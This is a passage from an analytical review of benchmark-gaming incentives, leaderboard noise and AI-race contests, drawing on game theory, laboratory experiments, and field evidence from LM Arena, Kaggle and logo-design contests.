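In the models so far, developers compete by improving their systems and have no control over errors in their scores. But a developer can also spend money to raise its score directly, by training its model on tasks that resemble the benchmark's questions or by testing many versions and publishing only the best result. When scores are less noisy, training for the test becomes more rewarding because each extra point is more likely to decide the ranking, while publishing the best of many results becomes less rewarding because the results vary less by chance.

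### Why spending on the score may never settle

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a game in which a benchmark designer first announces how it will test the models, and the developers then simultaneously choose how much to spend on benchmark-specific training. Each model has a fixed underlying quality, known to the developers but not to the designer. Its score rises with its quality and with this training, though each further unit of training adds less. The reward depends only on rank, and the score has no noise.

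The paper proves that such a game can have no stable outcome in four steps:

1. In a pure equilibrium, a better model never scores below a worse one. If it did, its developer could close the gap for no more than the rival spends to keep it open, and would gain at least as much by doing so.
2. The worst model therefore comes last whatever its developer spends on training for the test, so its developer spends nothing.
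3. The second-worst model then stays ahead of it for free, so its developer spends nothing either. The same reasoning applies all the way up the ranking, so nobody spends anything.
4. But if nobody spends anything, any developer that can overtake the next model up for less than the extra reward will do so.

The condition in the last step is easiest to meet when scores are close together, as they are on old benchmarks that every leading model nearly solves and on very hard ones where every model does badly.

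The paper's abstract states that no Nash equilibrium exists, but the proof covers only pure strategies. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 1, each unit of benchmark training costs 1, and the worse model needs 0.4 units to match the better one. This example meets all the paper's assumptions and has a mixed equilibrium but no pure one. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer spends nothing 40% of the time. Otherwise, the better model's developer spends a random amount between 0 and 0.6, and its rival spends a random amount between 0.4 and 1. The better model's developer expects a profit of 0.4 and its rival expects zero, and neither can raise its expected profit by changing its strategy.

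Chen and colleagues find the first step somewhat reassuring because it means that any competition that settles will rank the models in the right order. In the mixed equilibrium, however, the worse model ranks first 42% of the time, and the two developers together spend 60% of the prize without improving either model's underlying quality.

Noise could restore a pure equilibrium, as it does in the contests discussed earlier, but the authors leave noisy evaluations to future work.

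### Tuning every model before the test

They study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the evaluator trains every model on the same benchmark-specific data before scoring it. Because preparation has diminishing returns, this shared training removes most of the advantage of private preparation and makes further preparation less effective. Once overtaking a rival would cost every developer at least as much as the developer would gain, spending nothing on the benchmark is an equilibrium, and the scores rank the models by quality.

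To estimate how much shared training this takes, the authors trained five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family, on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning. Without shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 shared steps, where the experiment ended, they extrapolate that it would take 384,668 extra steps. They acknowledge that real competitors are likely to be closer in quality than these models, which differed greatly in size.

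A little shared training may still be enough to remove the temptation. If moving up one place were worth 1,000 training steps to a developer, the fitted curves imply that about four shared steps would be enough. However, the protocol requires extra computing power, and it partly measures how well a model adapts to new training instead of how well it already performs. The evaluator also has to be able to train each model, which for closed models requires the developer's cooperation.

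### How the weights direct investment

A designer can also influence developers through the weight it gives each item in the test. In the basic model of Haupt and colleagues, a single laboratory dislikes risk and is rewarded according to its score. With one item, the best weight is

w / (1 + ρσ²/k),

where w is the social value of improving the item, k is how easy it is to improve, σ² is the variance of the noise and ρ is the laboratory's aversion to risk. If w, k and ρ are all 1, a variance of 1 halves the weight and a variance of 4 cuts it to a fifth. Rewarding a noisy result exposes the laboratory to risk without giving it any more reason to invest.

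In an extension of the model, two identical, risk-neutral laboratories compete for a prize that goes to the one with the higher total score. Each item in the score has its own noise. How much a laboratory improves an item depends on the item's weight multiplied by how easy it is to improve.

Suppose the prize is worth 2 and the test has two items, each scored with an independent error of standard deviation 1. Doing better on the first item makes the model more useful, while doing better on the second only raises the score but costs a quarter as much.

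| Weight on the useful item | Useful improvement | Score-only improvement | Share of spending on the score-only item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.60 | 80% |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.56 | 0 | 0% |

With equal weights, laboratories spend four fifths of their money on the useless item because it is cheap to improve. Dropping that item raises useful investment by about 40% and cuts each laboratory's total spending by 60%.

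Real test items differ widely in how much it costs to improve performance on them. For a small model with 4 billion parameters, the authors estimated the cheapest way to improve on each item of a standard set. For half the items it was fine-tuning on example answers, at a median cost of $8,500. For 14% it was more pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, at a median of $250,000. Weighting all items equally would therefore give a laboratory an incentive to favour fine-tuning. Cheap improvements may still be useful, so a test designer has to judge which improvements matter.

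Developers with different strengths may respond differently to the same weights. In one example from Raman and colleagues, two categories have equal weight. Each of two developers is four times as productive in a different category and invests only in that one.

Using many tests can make an index harder to game, since a developer has to train for more of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares rigging a benchmark to bribing voters in an election, with datasets as the voters and models as the candidates. It finds that in the worst case, no efficient algorithm can identify the cheapest set of bribes. This offers limited protection, because a developer doesn't need the cheapest set, only one that works and fits its budget.

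### When a designer would choose a noisier test

The two-laboratory results assume a pure equilibrium. Haupt and colleagues note that this requires the noise to be dispersed enough relative to the prize, but do not calculate how much. In the running example with two equal developers, the minimum is s = 0.40√V, so the required noise doubles if the prize is four times as large. It also doubles if raising the score by a given amount takes a quarter of the resources. A race judged on a benchmark that is easy to game can therefore lack a pure equilibrium at a noise level that would be sufficient if the benchmark were harder to game.

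The best weights also depend on the size of the prize. Suppose two items are equally useful and equally expensive to improve, but the error variance is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. The designer wants to maximise the value of the winner's improvements minus both laboratories' costs.

| Prize | Best weight on the accurate item | Best weight on the noisy item |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
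| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 41% | 59% |

With a small prize, the designer favours the accurate item because it gives the laboratories a stronger incentive. With a large prize, they already invest too much. At a prize of 6 and equal weights, each laboratory would improve both items by 0.76. An improvement of 0.5 would be best, because the loser's work goes unused. The designer cannot shrink the prize, so it weakens the incentive by making the score noisier.

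### Publishing the best of ten

A developer can also raise its score without extra training. Suppose it privately tests 10 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest score. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the probability that all ten errors are below xσ is Φ(x)¹⁰. This probability is one half at x = 1.5, so the median of the highest error is 1.5σ. Its mean is 1.54σ. The next table assumes σ = 10 points and a rival that submits one equally good model.

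| Variants tested | Average gain | Chance of ranking above the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 3 | 8 points | 75% |
| 10 | 15 points | 91% |
| 27 | 20 points | 96% |

The last row uses the number of private variants that Meta tested on LM Arena before releasing Llama 4, as reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 2 million votes and 243 models. The researchers argued that the leaderboard was biased because a few large companies could test many variants and withdraw the scores they disliked. They recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

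In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed parts of the study but promised improvements. The platform, now called Arena, denied favouring large laboratories and said that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It also rejected the claim that identical models could get substantially different scores. In the example at issue, two copies of one model scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of about 27 and 20 points.

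Arena is right that a difference of 15 points is within the noise. But a developer that can publish either score will choose 1069, and so benefit from that noise. If the margins are 95% intervals, σ is roughly 10 to 14 points, and choosing the best of ten equally good variants would add 15 to 21 points.

A stronger defence is that Arena publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected on his blog that this reply does not address the paper's argument. The policy does not solve the problem if the published score includes votes from the private test, because votes the model won by luck still count. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, point out that if the platform instead uses only votes collected after the release, the developer gains nothing from luck in the private test.

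Private testing still gives developers some advantage when scores come from fresh votes. If the variants' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will appear about 22 points above average. About 11 of those points are real and would remain in a fresh test. This real gain reflects what LM Arena's voters like, which may not be what other users need. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Private testing also gives a developer more of that data.

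### Public copies and a way to discourage them

A developer can get the same benefit in public by releasing several near-identical models and advertising whichever ranks highest. Hays and colleagues call this a lottery-ticket effect. They simulated it with LM Arena's January 2026 ratings and found that one extra copy moved some models up seven or more places. The gains were larger in categories with fewer votes.

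Their remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. The platform then caps each model's score at the lowest score among the models ranked above it. Suppose a developer submits two copies of a model, which score 1069 and 1054. If it ranked the higher-scoring copy first, its best score is 1069. If it ranked the other copy first, both end up with 1054. Since the developer can't tell in advance which copy will score higher, its best score averages 1061.5, the same as if it had submitted one of the two at random.

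With enough models and votes, this provably removes almost all the gain from copying. If developers rank their models correctly, it also never increases the largest error in the scores. But a developer may have reason to rank them wrongly. If it cares most about the ranking of open models, it might place its open model above a better closed one, so that an unluckily low score for the closed model cannot lower the open model's score.

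### What a designer trades off when it reduces noise

Publishing only the best-scoring variant helps a developer less when scores are based on more votes or questions. Suppose a developer publishes the highest-scoring of 10 equally good variants, and a rival publishes a single model that is truly 10 points better. If each score has a standard error of σ = 10 points, the rival's model ranks first only 32% of the time. With four times as many votes, σ falls to 5 and the rival's model ranks first 66% of the time.

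Training for the test changes in the opposite direction. Suppose developers in the running example can raise their scores either by improving capability or by gaming the benchmark, and each level of gaming takes half as much effort as the same gain in capability. One developer starts with a true lead of 0.5. The last column shows what happens if only its rival is willing to game the benchmark.

| s | Capability investment by each | Score each adds by gaming | Better developer ranks first if both game | If only the rival games |
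|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 55% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 69% | 39% |

When both developers game, their efforts cancel out. Reducing the noise improves the ranking and raises useful investment, but gaming grows in proportion and accounts for two thirds of all spending. When only the rival games, reducing the noise makes the ranking worse, because it gives the rival a reason to game more. As in the earlier results, if the lead were large compared with the noise, reducing the noise further would lower both kinds of investment.

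The best noise level depends on how much gaming costs. Suppose the two developers are equal, each unit of capability in the winning model is worth 1 to its users, and all spending counts as a cost. Without gaming, the best noise level is s = 0.80. With gaming at half the cost, it rises to about 2.4, because the benefit of the stronger incentive at lower noise no longer justifies the money it wastes. If noise stayed at s = 0.80 with gaming at this cost, the two developers would spend more than their improvements are worth.

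These figures leave out the benefit to customers of identifying the better model, which would favour a more accurate test. The test needs less noise when gaming is more expensive. If a protocol such as tune-before-test made gaming ten times as expensive, the best noise level would fall back to about 0.96.

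## Laboratory experiments on noisy contests and AI races

Experimenters can set the ranking noise in a contest, pay participants by its rules, and compare their investment with the equilibrium prediction. Such experiments support the prediction that equal rivals invest less when the ranking is noisier, although the effect is smaller than predicted. The results match the predictions about randomising less closely. Two recent experiments present the contest as an AI race, but they show players everyone's exact position, so they do not test measurement noise.

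### Noise and investment

*Tournaments and Piece Rates* (Bull, Schotter and Weigelt, 1987) reports an early test of Lazear and Rosen's contest. Participants competed in pairs. Each chose a number from a table in which higher numbers cost more, the experimenters added a random number to it, and the higher total won the larger prize. Average choices came close to the equilibrium, but individual choices varied much more than under a piece rate, which pays a fixed amount per unit of output. Theory predicts a single best number in both cases. However, contestants have to guess what their opponents will do, while piece-rate workers only have to compare pay with cost.

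An experiment with 124 participants in Turkey, mostly students, tested whether people adjust correctly when the noise changes, which a good match at one noise level does not show. Each participant faced the same opponent for ten rounds, bid between 0 and 100 units, and paid the bid squared divided by 100. The experimenters multiplied each bid by a random number, and the higher product won a prize of 80 or 120. The random number was between 0.5 and 1.5 for 64 participants (low noise) and between 0 and 2 for 60 (high noise).

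When two bids are equal, raising one of them by 1% increases its chance of winning by 1 percentage point under low noise and by half a percentage point under high noise. Setting this benefit equal to the extra cost gives the equilibrium bids in the table.

| Prize | Predicted bid, low noise | Predicted bid, high noise | Predicted fall | Observed fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 77.5 | 54.8 | 22.7 | 6.7 |
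| 80 | 63.2 | 44.7 | 18.5 | 7.8 |

Noise reduced bids by only 30–40% of the predicted amount. In the first round, participants bid about the equilibrium amount under high noise and significantly less than the equilibrium amount under low noise. Their low bids under low noise are understandable, because both players' expected profit in that equilibrium is zero. The size of the prize had no effect on bids, although theory predicts that the larger prize raises them by about 22%. The experimenters gave the larger prize to participants who did better in a quiz, so this comparison also reflects differences between the two groups.

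The same participants then competed in teams of two. Noise reduced bids when a team's score depended on its higher bid, but had no effect when the score depended on the lower bid or the sum of both. An AI laboratory is also a team, so it may not respond to noise as individuals do.

In theory, noise benefits equally matched rivals because it leads them to put in less effort. *On the Choice of Risk and Effort in Tournaments* (2010) tested whether people take advantage of this. Two players each chose between a more and a less variable source of luck, then saw the overall risk and chose their effort. They worked less when luck varied more, as predicted, but did not learn to choose the more variable option. People may therefore respond sensibly to noise without seeing that more of it would benefit them.

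Another experiment varied the shape of the noise and found no significant difference in average effort between evenly spread luck and luck with a long tail of bad outcomes. Theory predicts this result when an organiser sets the best prizes for each kind of luck. Nobody sets the prizes this way in an AI race, so the shape of the noise could still matter there.

### Do people randomise?

In a lottery contest (the ratio contest with r = 1), theory predicts that each of two equal players will spend exactly a quarter of the prize. In an all-pay auction, it predicts that each will randomise and spend half the prize on average. Experiments have repeatedly found that players spend more than predicted in lottery contests, but Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998) and Ernst and Thöni (2013) found average spending close to the prediction in two-player all-pay auctions.

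Overspending returns when more than two people bid in an all-pay auction, as in an experiment by Davis and Reilly (1998). In equilibrium, bidders' total spending equals the value of the prize on average, so when they overspend, they lose money as a group. People may overspend because they enjoy winning. In some experiments, participants paid to win a prize worth nothing, and those who did also tended to overspend on real prizes. However, these participants may instead have misunderstood both contests.

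Overspending is less common in contests of the kind Bull and colleagues studied, which resemble the running example. In these contests, a player who invests nothing can still win by luck, and each extra unit of investment usually costs more than the last. Either feature could discourage high bids, and so could a dislike of noise. The lottery results are therefore weak evidence that AI developers will spend more than the running example predicts.

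Average bids can match the theory even when individual bids do not. Ernst and Thöni studied all-pay auctions with two and three bidders and found that participants randomised, but chose very low and very high bids much more often than intermediate ones, whereas the two-player equilibrium makes every amount equally likely. Ordinary risk aversion could not explain this pattern, but prospect theory could, because it assumes that people judge gains and losses from a reference point and care less about each additional unit gained or lost.

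A simple version of that assumption shows how this works. Suppose people value gains and losses by their square roots, so losing 4 feels only twice as bad as losing 1. With two bidders and a prize of 1, a bidder is indifferent between all amounts if the chance that the rival bids less than x is

√x / (√x + √(1 − x)).

About 37% of bids then fall in the lowest quarter of the range and another 37% in the highest, leaving 27% for the middle half. The standard equilibrium puts 25% in each outer quarter and 50% in the middle. Average spending is half the prize in both cases. If developers behaved this way in a race with an accurate ranking, total spending might look normal even though individual developers either invested very heavily or hardly competed.

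In some equilibria with four equal bidders, one or two often bid zero, so many zero bids do not by themselves contradict the standard theory. Variation in bids also does not prove that people are following a mixed strategy, because bids vary widely even in lottery contests, where theory predicts a single amount. Differences in AI developers' budgets could likewise come from mistakes, habits or different beliefs about the prize.

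### Feedback and patent races

News that a rival is doing well can discourage people more than standard theory predicts. Gill and Prowse (2012) had pairs of players perform a task one after the other, with the second seeing the first one's score. Each point of difference changed the chance of winning by one percentage point, however large the gap. The second player's next point was therefore worth just as much after a high first score as after a low one, yet second players reduced their effort when the first score was high. In the running example, an extra unit is worth less when the gap is large, which would add to the discouragement.

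Feedback during repeated contests has produced less consistent results. Fallucchi and colleagues (2013) found that telling participants more about rivals' efforts lowered total effort in a 60-round lottery contest. This result was an exception among such experiments, perhaps because others gave participants less time to learn (one lasted only 20 rounds).

Silipo (2005) tested a patent race based on the model by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in which a tiny lead can make a rival quit. He let participants cooperate, and varied the head start and the size of the prize. Players often cooperated when they started level, but less often when one had a head start. When the prize was small, cooperation usually collapsed near the finishing line. In pairs that did not cooperate, the player who fell behind tended to give up, as the theory predicts.

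Experiments give the theory less support when progress is random. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader invests more than the follower, and found only limited support for it. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied research races with several prizes and no fixed end. Their theory predicts that small changes in conditions determine whether competition continues or one firm takes a permanent lead, but participants were much less sensitive to the conditions. In most treatments one player ended up firmly ahead, and investment was highest when the players were close.

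Breitmoser and colleagues could explain this behaviour with a model in which people usually choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. This finding supports the broad prediction that close races between AI developers raise investment more than it supports any exact threshold at which a trailing developer quits.

### An AI race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added a choice about safety. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and analysed the choices of 338. Each person acted as a company racing against one other participant.

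In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more in that round, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. From round 5 onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races were expected to last nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, and tied players split the prize.

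The winner then risked losing everything it had earned. The probability of this loss was the share of its choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk. If the players tied, both faced this risk, but a losing player did not.

The table gives a player's expected earnings in a nine-round race if each player always makes the same choice.

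| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

At 10%, a player earns more from unsafe development whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more if both are unsafe than if both are safe. At 60% and 90%, both would earn more if both were safe, but neither wants to be safe alone.

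The researchers also considered two strategies that copy the rival's previous choice, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. These make an always-safe player vulnerable, because a rival can choose unsafe development once, stay half a step ahead and win with little risk. Among these four strategies, equilibrium play is entirely unsafe at 10% and 60%. At 90%, both players start safe and copy each other, so neither makes an unsafe choice.

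Participants made unsafe choices 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At every risk level, their rate of unsafe choices was closer to 50% than to the equilibrium rate. They took fewer risks than the equilibrium predicts at the two lower levels and far more at the highest. The equilibrium calculation leaves out more complicated strategies, so part of this gap may not be due to mistakes.

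The researchers had predicted that people would behave more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate gambling task would identify the participants who took more risks in the race. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% treatment later, and in a simple comparison, participants in that treatment made significantly more unsafe choices. But South Africans made up 69% of that group and only 23% of the 60% group. After the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

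### Does falling behind make people less safe?

The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory, unplanned analysis and depends on what happened in the previous round. If both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds that they chose unsafe development by about 26% (p = 0.048). A player who would choose unsafe development 60% of the time when level would choose it about 67% of the time when one step behind. Without an adjustment for the player's first choice in the race, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

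Adding up the coefficients from the same analysis gives the effect of a lead in the other situations.

| Previous round | Change in odds of an unsafe choice per step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both unsafe | +23% |

If falling behind always made people choose less safely, every figure would be negative. However, these estimates may understate the effect because unsafe choices move a player ahead, so the leaders tend to be people who were already inclined to make them. The experimenters could separate the effect of falling behind from players' existing inclinations by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

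A rival's last choice predicted unsafe development better than falling behind did. Among players who had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen unsafe development. But in the model the researchers had planned in advance, which accounted for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the ratio fell to 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The experiment gives tentative evidence that people copy unsafe rivals, and weaker evidence that falling behind has an effect of its own.

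### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-player game, each against copies of itself. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, compared with 56% for people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose unsafe development 22% of the time, and its Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time.

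The next table covers whole races for five of the models. The benchmark is a simulation in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
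| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, but the change was much smaller than in the benchmark. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human averages but did not reproduce the range of human behaviour. When the researchers grouped similar sequences of moves, human sequences appeared in all eleven groups, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe groups.

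Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development at 10% risk and almost never at 90%, as in the benchmark. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also chose safe development at 60%, where the benchmark is almost entirely unsafe. At that risk level, each player earns 59 units instead of 27 if both choose safety. Playing against a copy of itself may have helped it choose safety, since both players were likely to make the same choice.

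The models also responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take risks, it instead chose unsafe development more often when leading than when last, possibly because unsafe choices had put those players in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's rate hardly depended on its position. Across the models tested with such descriptions, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

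A model can make valid moves without understanding the race. The researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the race only 22% of the time and expected earnings only 17%. Telling it the immediate consequences of each choice raised its unsafe rate from 52% to 61%. The test does not show that the other seven models had the same difficulty, but it is a reason to check any model's understanding before treating its choices as a deliberate strategy.

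### An experiment that would test measurement noise

In both studies, players saw everyone's exact progress and the prize went to whoever had actually gone further, so there was no ranking noise or information noise about position. Players were uncertain about when the race would end or whether the winner would suffer a setback, but not about who was ahead.

An experimenter could test the two kinds of noise separately and together, using four groups. One group would play the existing game. A second would see exact positions, but a random error would be added to each player's final score, and the higher resulting score would win the prize. In a third, true progress would decide the winner, but players would see only a noisy estimate of their rival's position. The fourth would have both kinds of noise.

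In theory, players in the second group should have less reason to be unsafe when they are close than players in the existing game. In the existing game, an unsafe choice that turns a tie into a half-step lead raises a player's expected prize by 50 units, before counting the risk of a setback. The increase falls to 19 units if the score-gap noise has a standard deviation of 1 step, and to 10 units if the standard deviation is 2 steps. The third group would show whether people who cannot see the gap assume that they are behind and take more risks.

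The experimenter would also have to hide each round's earnings until the end, because a player who chooses safe development and receives 0.6 units knows that the rival was unsafe, and could work out the exact gap by keeping count. Showing the rival's choices three rounds late, instead of with an error, would test observation lag. The groups would have to be large, since a difference of 8 percentage points between two risk levels was barely significant with about 50 pairs at each level.

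### From small stakes to AI laboratories

Laboratory contests are most useful for testing the direction of an effect, because the experimenter controls the noise and knows the equilibrium. They are a poor guide to the size of the effect in an AI race, partly because mistakes cost participants little. In the Turkish experiment, the larger prize was worth 9 lira, about 34 minutes' pay at the minimum wage. Under low noise, a participant who bid 60 instead of 77.5 against an opponent bidding the equilibrium amount would have lost about 2 units on average, or 0.15 lira. For a developer competing for a $10 billion prize, the same proportional loss would be about $170 million.

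A large developer therefore has much more reason than the participants had to analyse the contest carefully, which should bring its choices closer to the equilibrium. But its problem is also harder, because it has to estimate the prize, the costs and the distribution of the noise, all of which the participants knew. Careful analysis also won't remove an executive's desire to win for its own sake.

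The stakes matter even more for safety. In the AI-race experiment, the prize was worth £2, and a setback hurt only the player who caused it. People might be more careful if a failure could harm others, or less careful if their rivals would bear part of the harm. Replacing students with older people would not solve this problem, because the participants were already adults from an online platform, and their average age was 28.

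Experiments in real firms reduce some of these differences. In *The Effects of Prize Spread and Noise in Elimination Tournaments*, Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues (2011) tested predictions about prizes and noise by running tournaments among randomly selected stores in a retail chain with 208 branches. There are too few frontier AI laboratories for an experiment of this kind, and no experimenter controls the prize they compete for.

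## Evidence from scored competitions and from AI developers

Online competitions resemble an AI race more than most laboratory experiments do, because people choose to enter them and work for days or months on real problems. Some also publish a noisy ranking during the competition, so researchers can compare what competitors saw with what they did next.

### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Companies and public agencies use the website Kaggle to run prediction contests, such as identifying plankton species from images. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 of these contests. The average prize was about $30,000, the largest was $500,000, and the contests had an average of 894 teams each.

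Kaggle splits the test data into two parts and does not tell teams which examples are in each. It scores every submission on the first part immediately and posts the score on a public leaderboard. The score on the second part stays secret until the contest ends and decides the prize. The public leaderboard therefore adds information noise but not ranking noise, whereas an AI leaderboard can add both.

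The two scores had a correlation of 0.99, yet the team at the top of the final public leaderboard won only 29 of the 57 contests. The second-placed team won 13, and one winner had been in 54th place. The correlation is high because it covers the whole field, including many weak submissions. If both scores have the same spread, a correlation of 0.99 still leaves a typical difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between them, which is enough to reorder a few close leaders. The top public score is also probably due in part to luck. Teams scoring in the top quarter made 40 submissions each on average, so they had many chances of a lucky result.

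### How teams react to the ranking

Teams that fell behind were more likely to stop submitting. A typical submission had about a 6% chance of being the team's last, and each standard deviation between its score and the best public score added 2.8 percentage points to that chance. Among competitive teams, this gap made almost no difference.

Lemus and Marshall also found that after a submission noticeably raised the top score, teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more, while the others submitted about 4% less. This fits the theory that extra effort is worth most to those near the front. But part of the difference may arise because teams that worked harder after the change were more likely to finish in the top ten.

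The researchers found no sign that Kaggle teams held back strong submissions until late in the contest to avoid provoking their best rivals. Submissions that raised the top score arrived evenly over time. Teams learn how well a submission does only by entering it, so they would lose useful feedback by waiting. AI developers can test their models privately, so they lose less by holding them back.

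### Contests without a leaderboard

All 57 contests had a public leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall had to estimate what would have happened without one. In their model, after each submission a team sees the leaderboard, learns the cost of another attempt, and decides whether to continue or quit. Each new score is a random draw, and stronger teams draw from a better distribution. The researchers estimated the costs and score distributions separately for each contest, then recalculated the equilibrium for teams that could see only their own scores.

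On average, hiding the leaderboard reduced the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the reduction came from the stronger teams. But in about a fifth of the contests, hiding the leaderboard improved the best score. The leaderboard increased submissions most where attempts were expensive relative to the prize and where the stronger teams' scores varied widely. Lemus and Marshall explain that when scores vary widely, the lead changes more often, so a team that is behind has more reason to continue.

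They also ran a randomised trial with 220 students in 44 small contests, each with a $50 prize. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 without one, and their best scores were higher. This effect is much larger than the model's, but students without a leaderboard received no feedback, not even their own scores, so they lacked a way to learn which predictions worked as well as information about their rivals.

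Both methods compare a leaderboard with no leaderboard, so they cannot show the effect of making a leaderboard more accurate. Researchers might be able to study this with the Kaggle data, because the share of test data used for the public scores varied between 10% and 90%.

*Idea Generation and the Role of Feedback* reports field experiments that compared no feedback, random feedback and accurate feedback in six logo design contests. Accurate feedback was associated with more participation and better entries on average, but six contests are too few to estimate the size of the effect with much confidence.

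### Feedback in design contests

*Performance Feedback in Competitive Product Development* (Gross, 2017) studied 4,294 logo contests on a commercial platform. A typical contest offered about $300 and attracted 37 designers, who could enter as many designs as they liked. The sponsor could rate each design from one to five stars. Designers saw their own ratings and the overall distribution of ratings, but not the rating of any particular rival design.

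Gross calculated each designer's chance of winning as of their first rating. Designers were least likely to quit when that chance was near 50% and most likely when it was near 0% or 100%. This is field evidence for a central prediction of the theory, that competitors have the strongest incentive to invest when the race is close.

Ratings also helped designers improve. Among those whose first design earned one star, 51% did better with their second if they had already seen the rating, compared with 26% if they had not. To weigh this benefit against the loss of discouraged designers, Gross estimated designers' costs and simulated contests under different feedback policies. The table compares two of these policies with a policy of giving no feedback.

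| Feedback | Total designs | Five-star designs |
|---|---|---|
| Some designs rated | 3% fewer | 4.5 times as many |
| All designs rated | 10% fewer | 5.5 times as many |

Nearly all of the gain came from learning what the sponsor wanted. When the simulated ratings affected only who continued, the number of five-star designs rose by 15%. When designers could learn from their own ratings but could not see how anyone was doing before deciding whether to continue, the number rose about ninefold. Private ratings also produced slightly more top designs than public ratings. Each simulated contest had only three designers, so these figures may not apply to contests with many designers.

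For AI, this suggests that an evaluator could provide much of the benefit of feedback without publishing a ranking by giving a developer a detailed private report on its model's weaknesses. The comparison is imperfect because logo designers have to discover one sponsor's taste, while AI developers can measure many kinds of progress themselves.

Gross (2018), in *Creativity Under Fire*, found that more intense competition led designers to try original ideas instead of adjusting their earlier work, but that heavy competition made them stop altogether. A developer that is moderately behind might similarly turn to a riskier research project, while one that is far behind might give up.

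### Do AI developers catch up where they lag?

Raman and colleagues tested whether developers catch up with their rivals by examining 106 changes in developers' top-rated models on LM Arena. The changes covered 12 developers and eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each change, they compared the old model's gap to the best rival in a category with the new model's improvement in that category.

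Developers improved by 4.8 points more, on average, when their gap to the leader was 10 points larger (95% confidence interval about 2.5 to 7.1). The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers and stronger for weaker models. Because the comparison adjusts for each developer's usual position in each category, it shows that developers recover where they are further behind than usual. They can do this without ever catching the leader.

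This helps explain how catching up can coexist with lasting strengths. In 29 of 104 pairs of a developer and a category, the developer was either above what its overall level would predict in every quarter or below it in every quarter. If each quarter's result were a coin toss, the expected number of such pairs over ten quarters would be less than one. Developers often keep the same top model for more than a quarter, so this comparison overstates the evidence, but 29 is still far more than chance would produce. For example, Anthropic's models were persistently weaker in the English category, and Cohere's were stronger in creative writing.

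### Could luck explain the catching up?

Regression to the mean could make developers appear to catch up. An unusually low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nobody reacts to it. If voters happen to underrate a model, its measured gap to the leader is too large, and its successor will probably seem to have improved.

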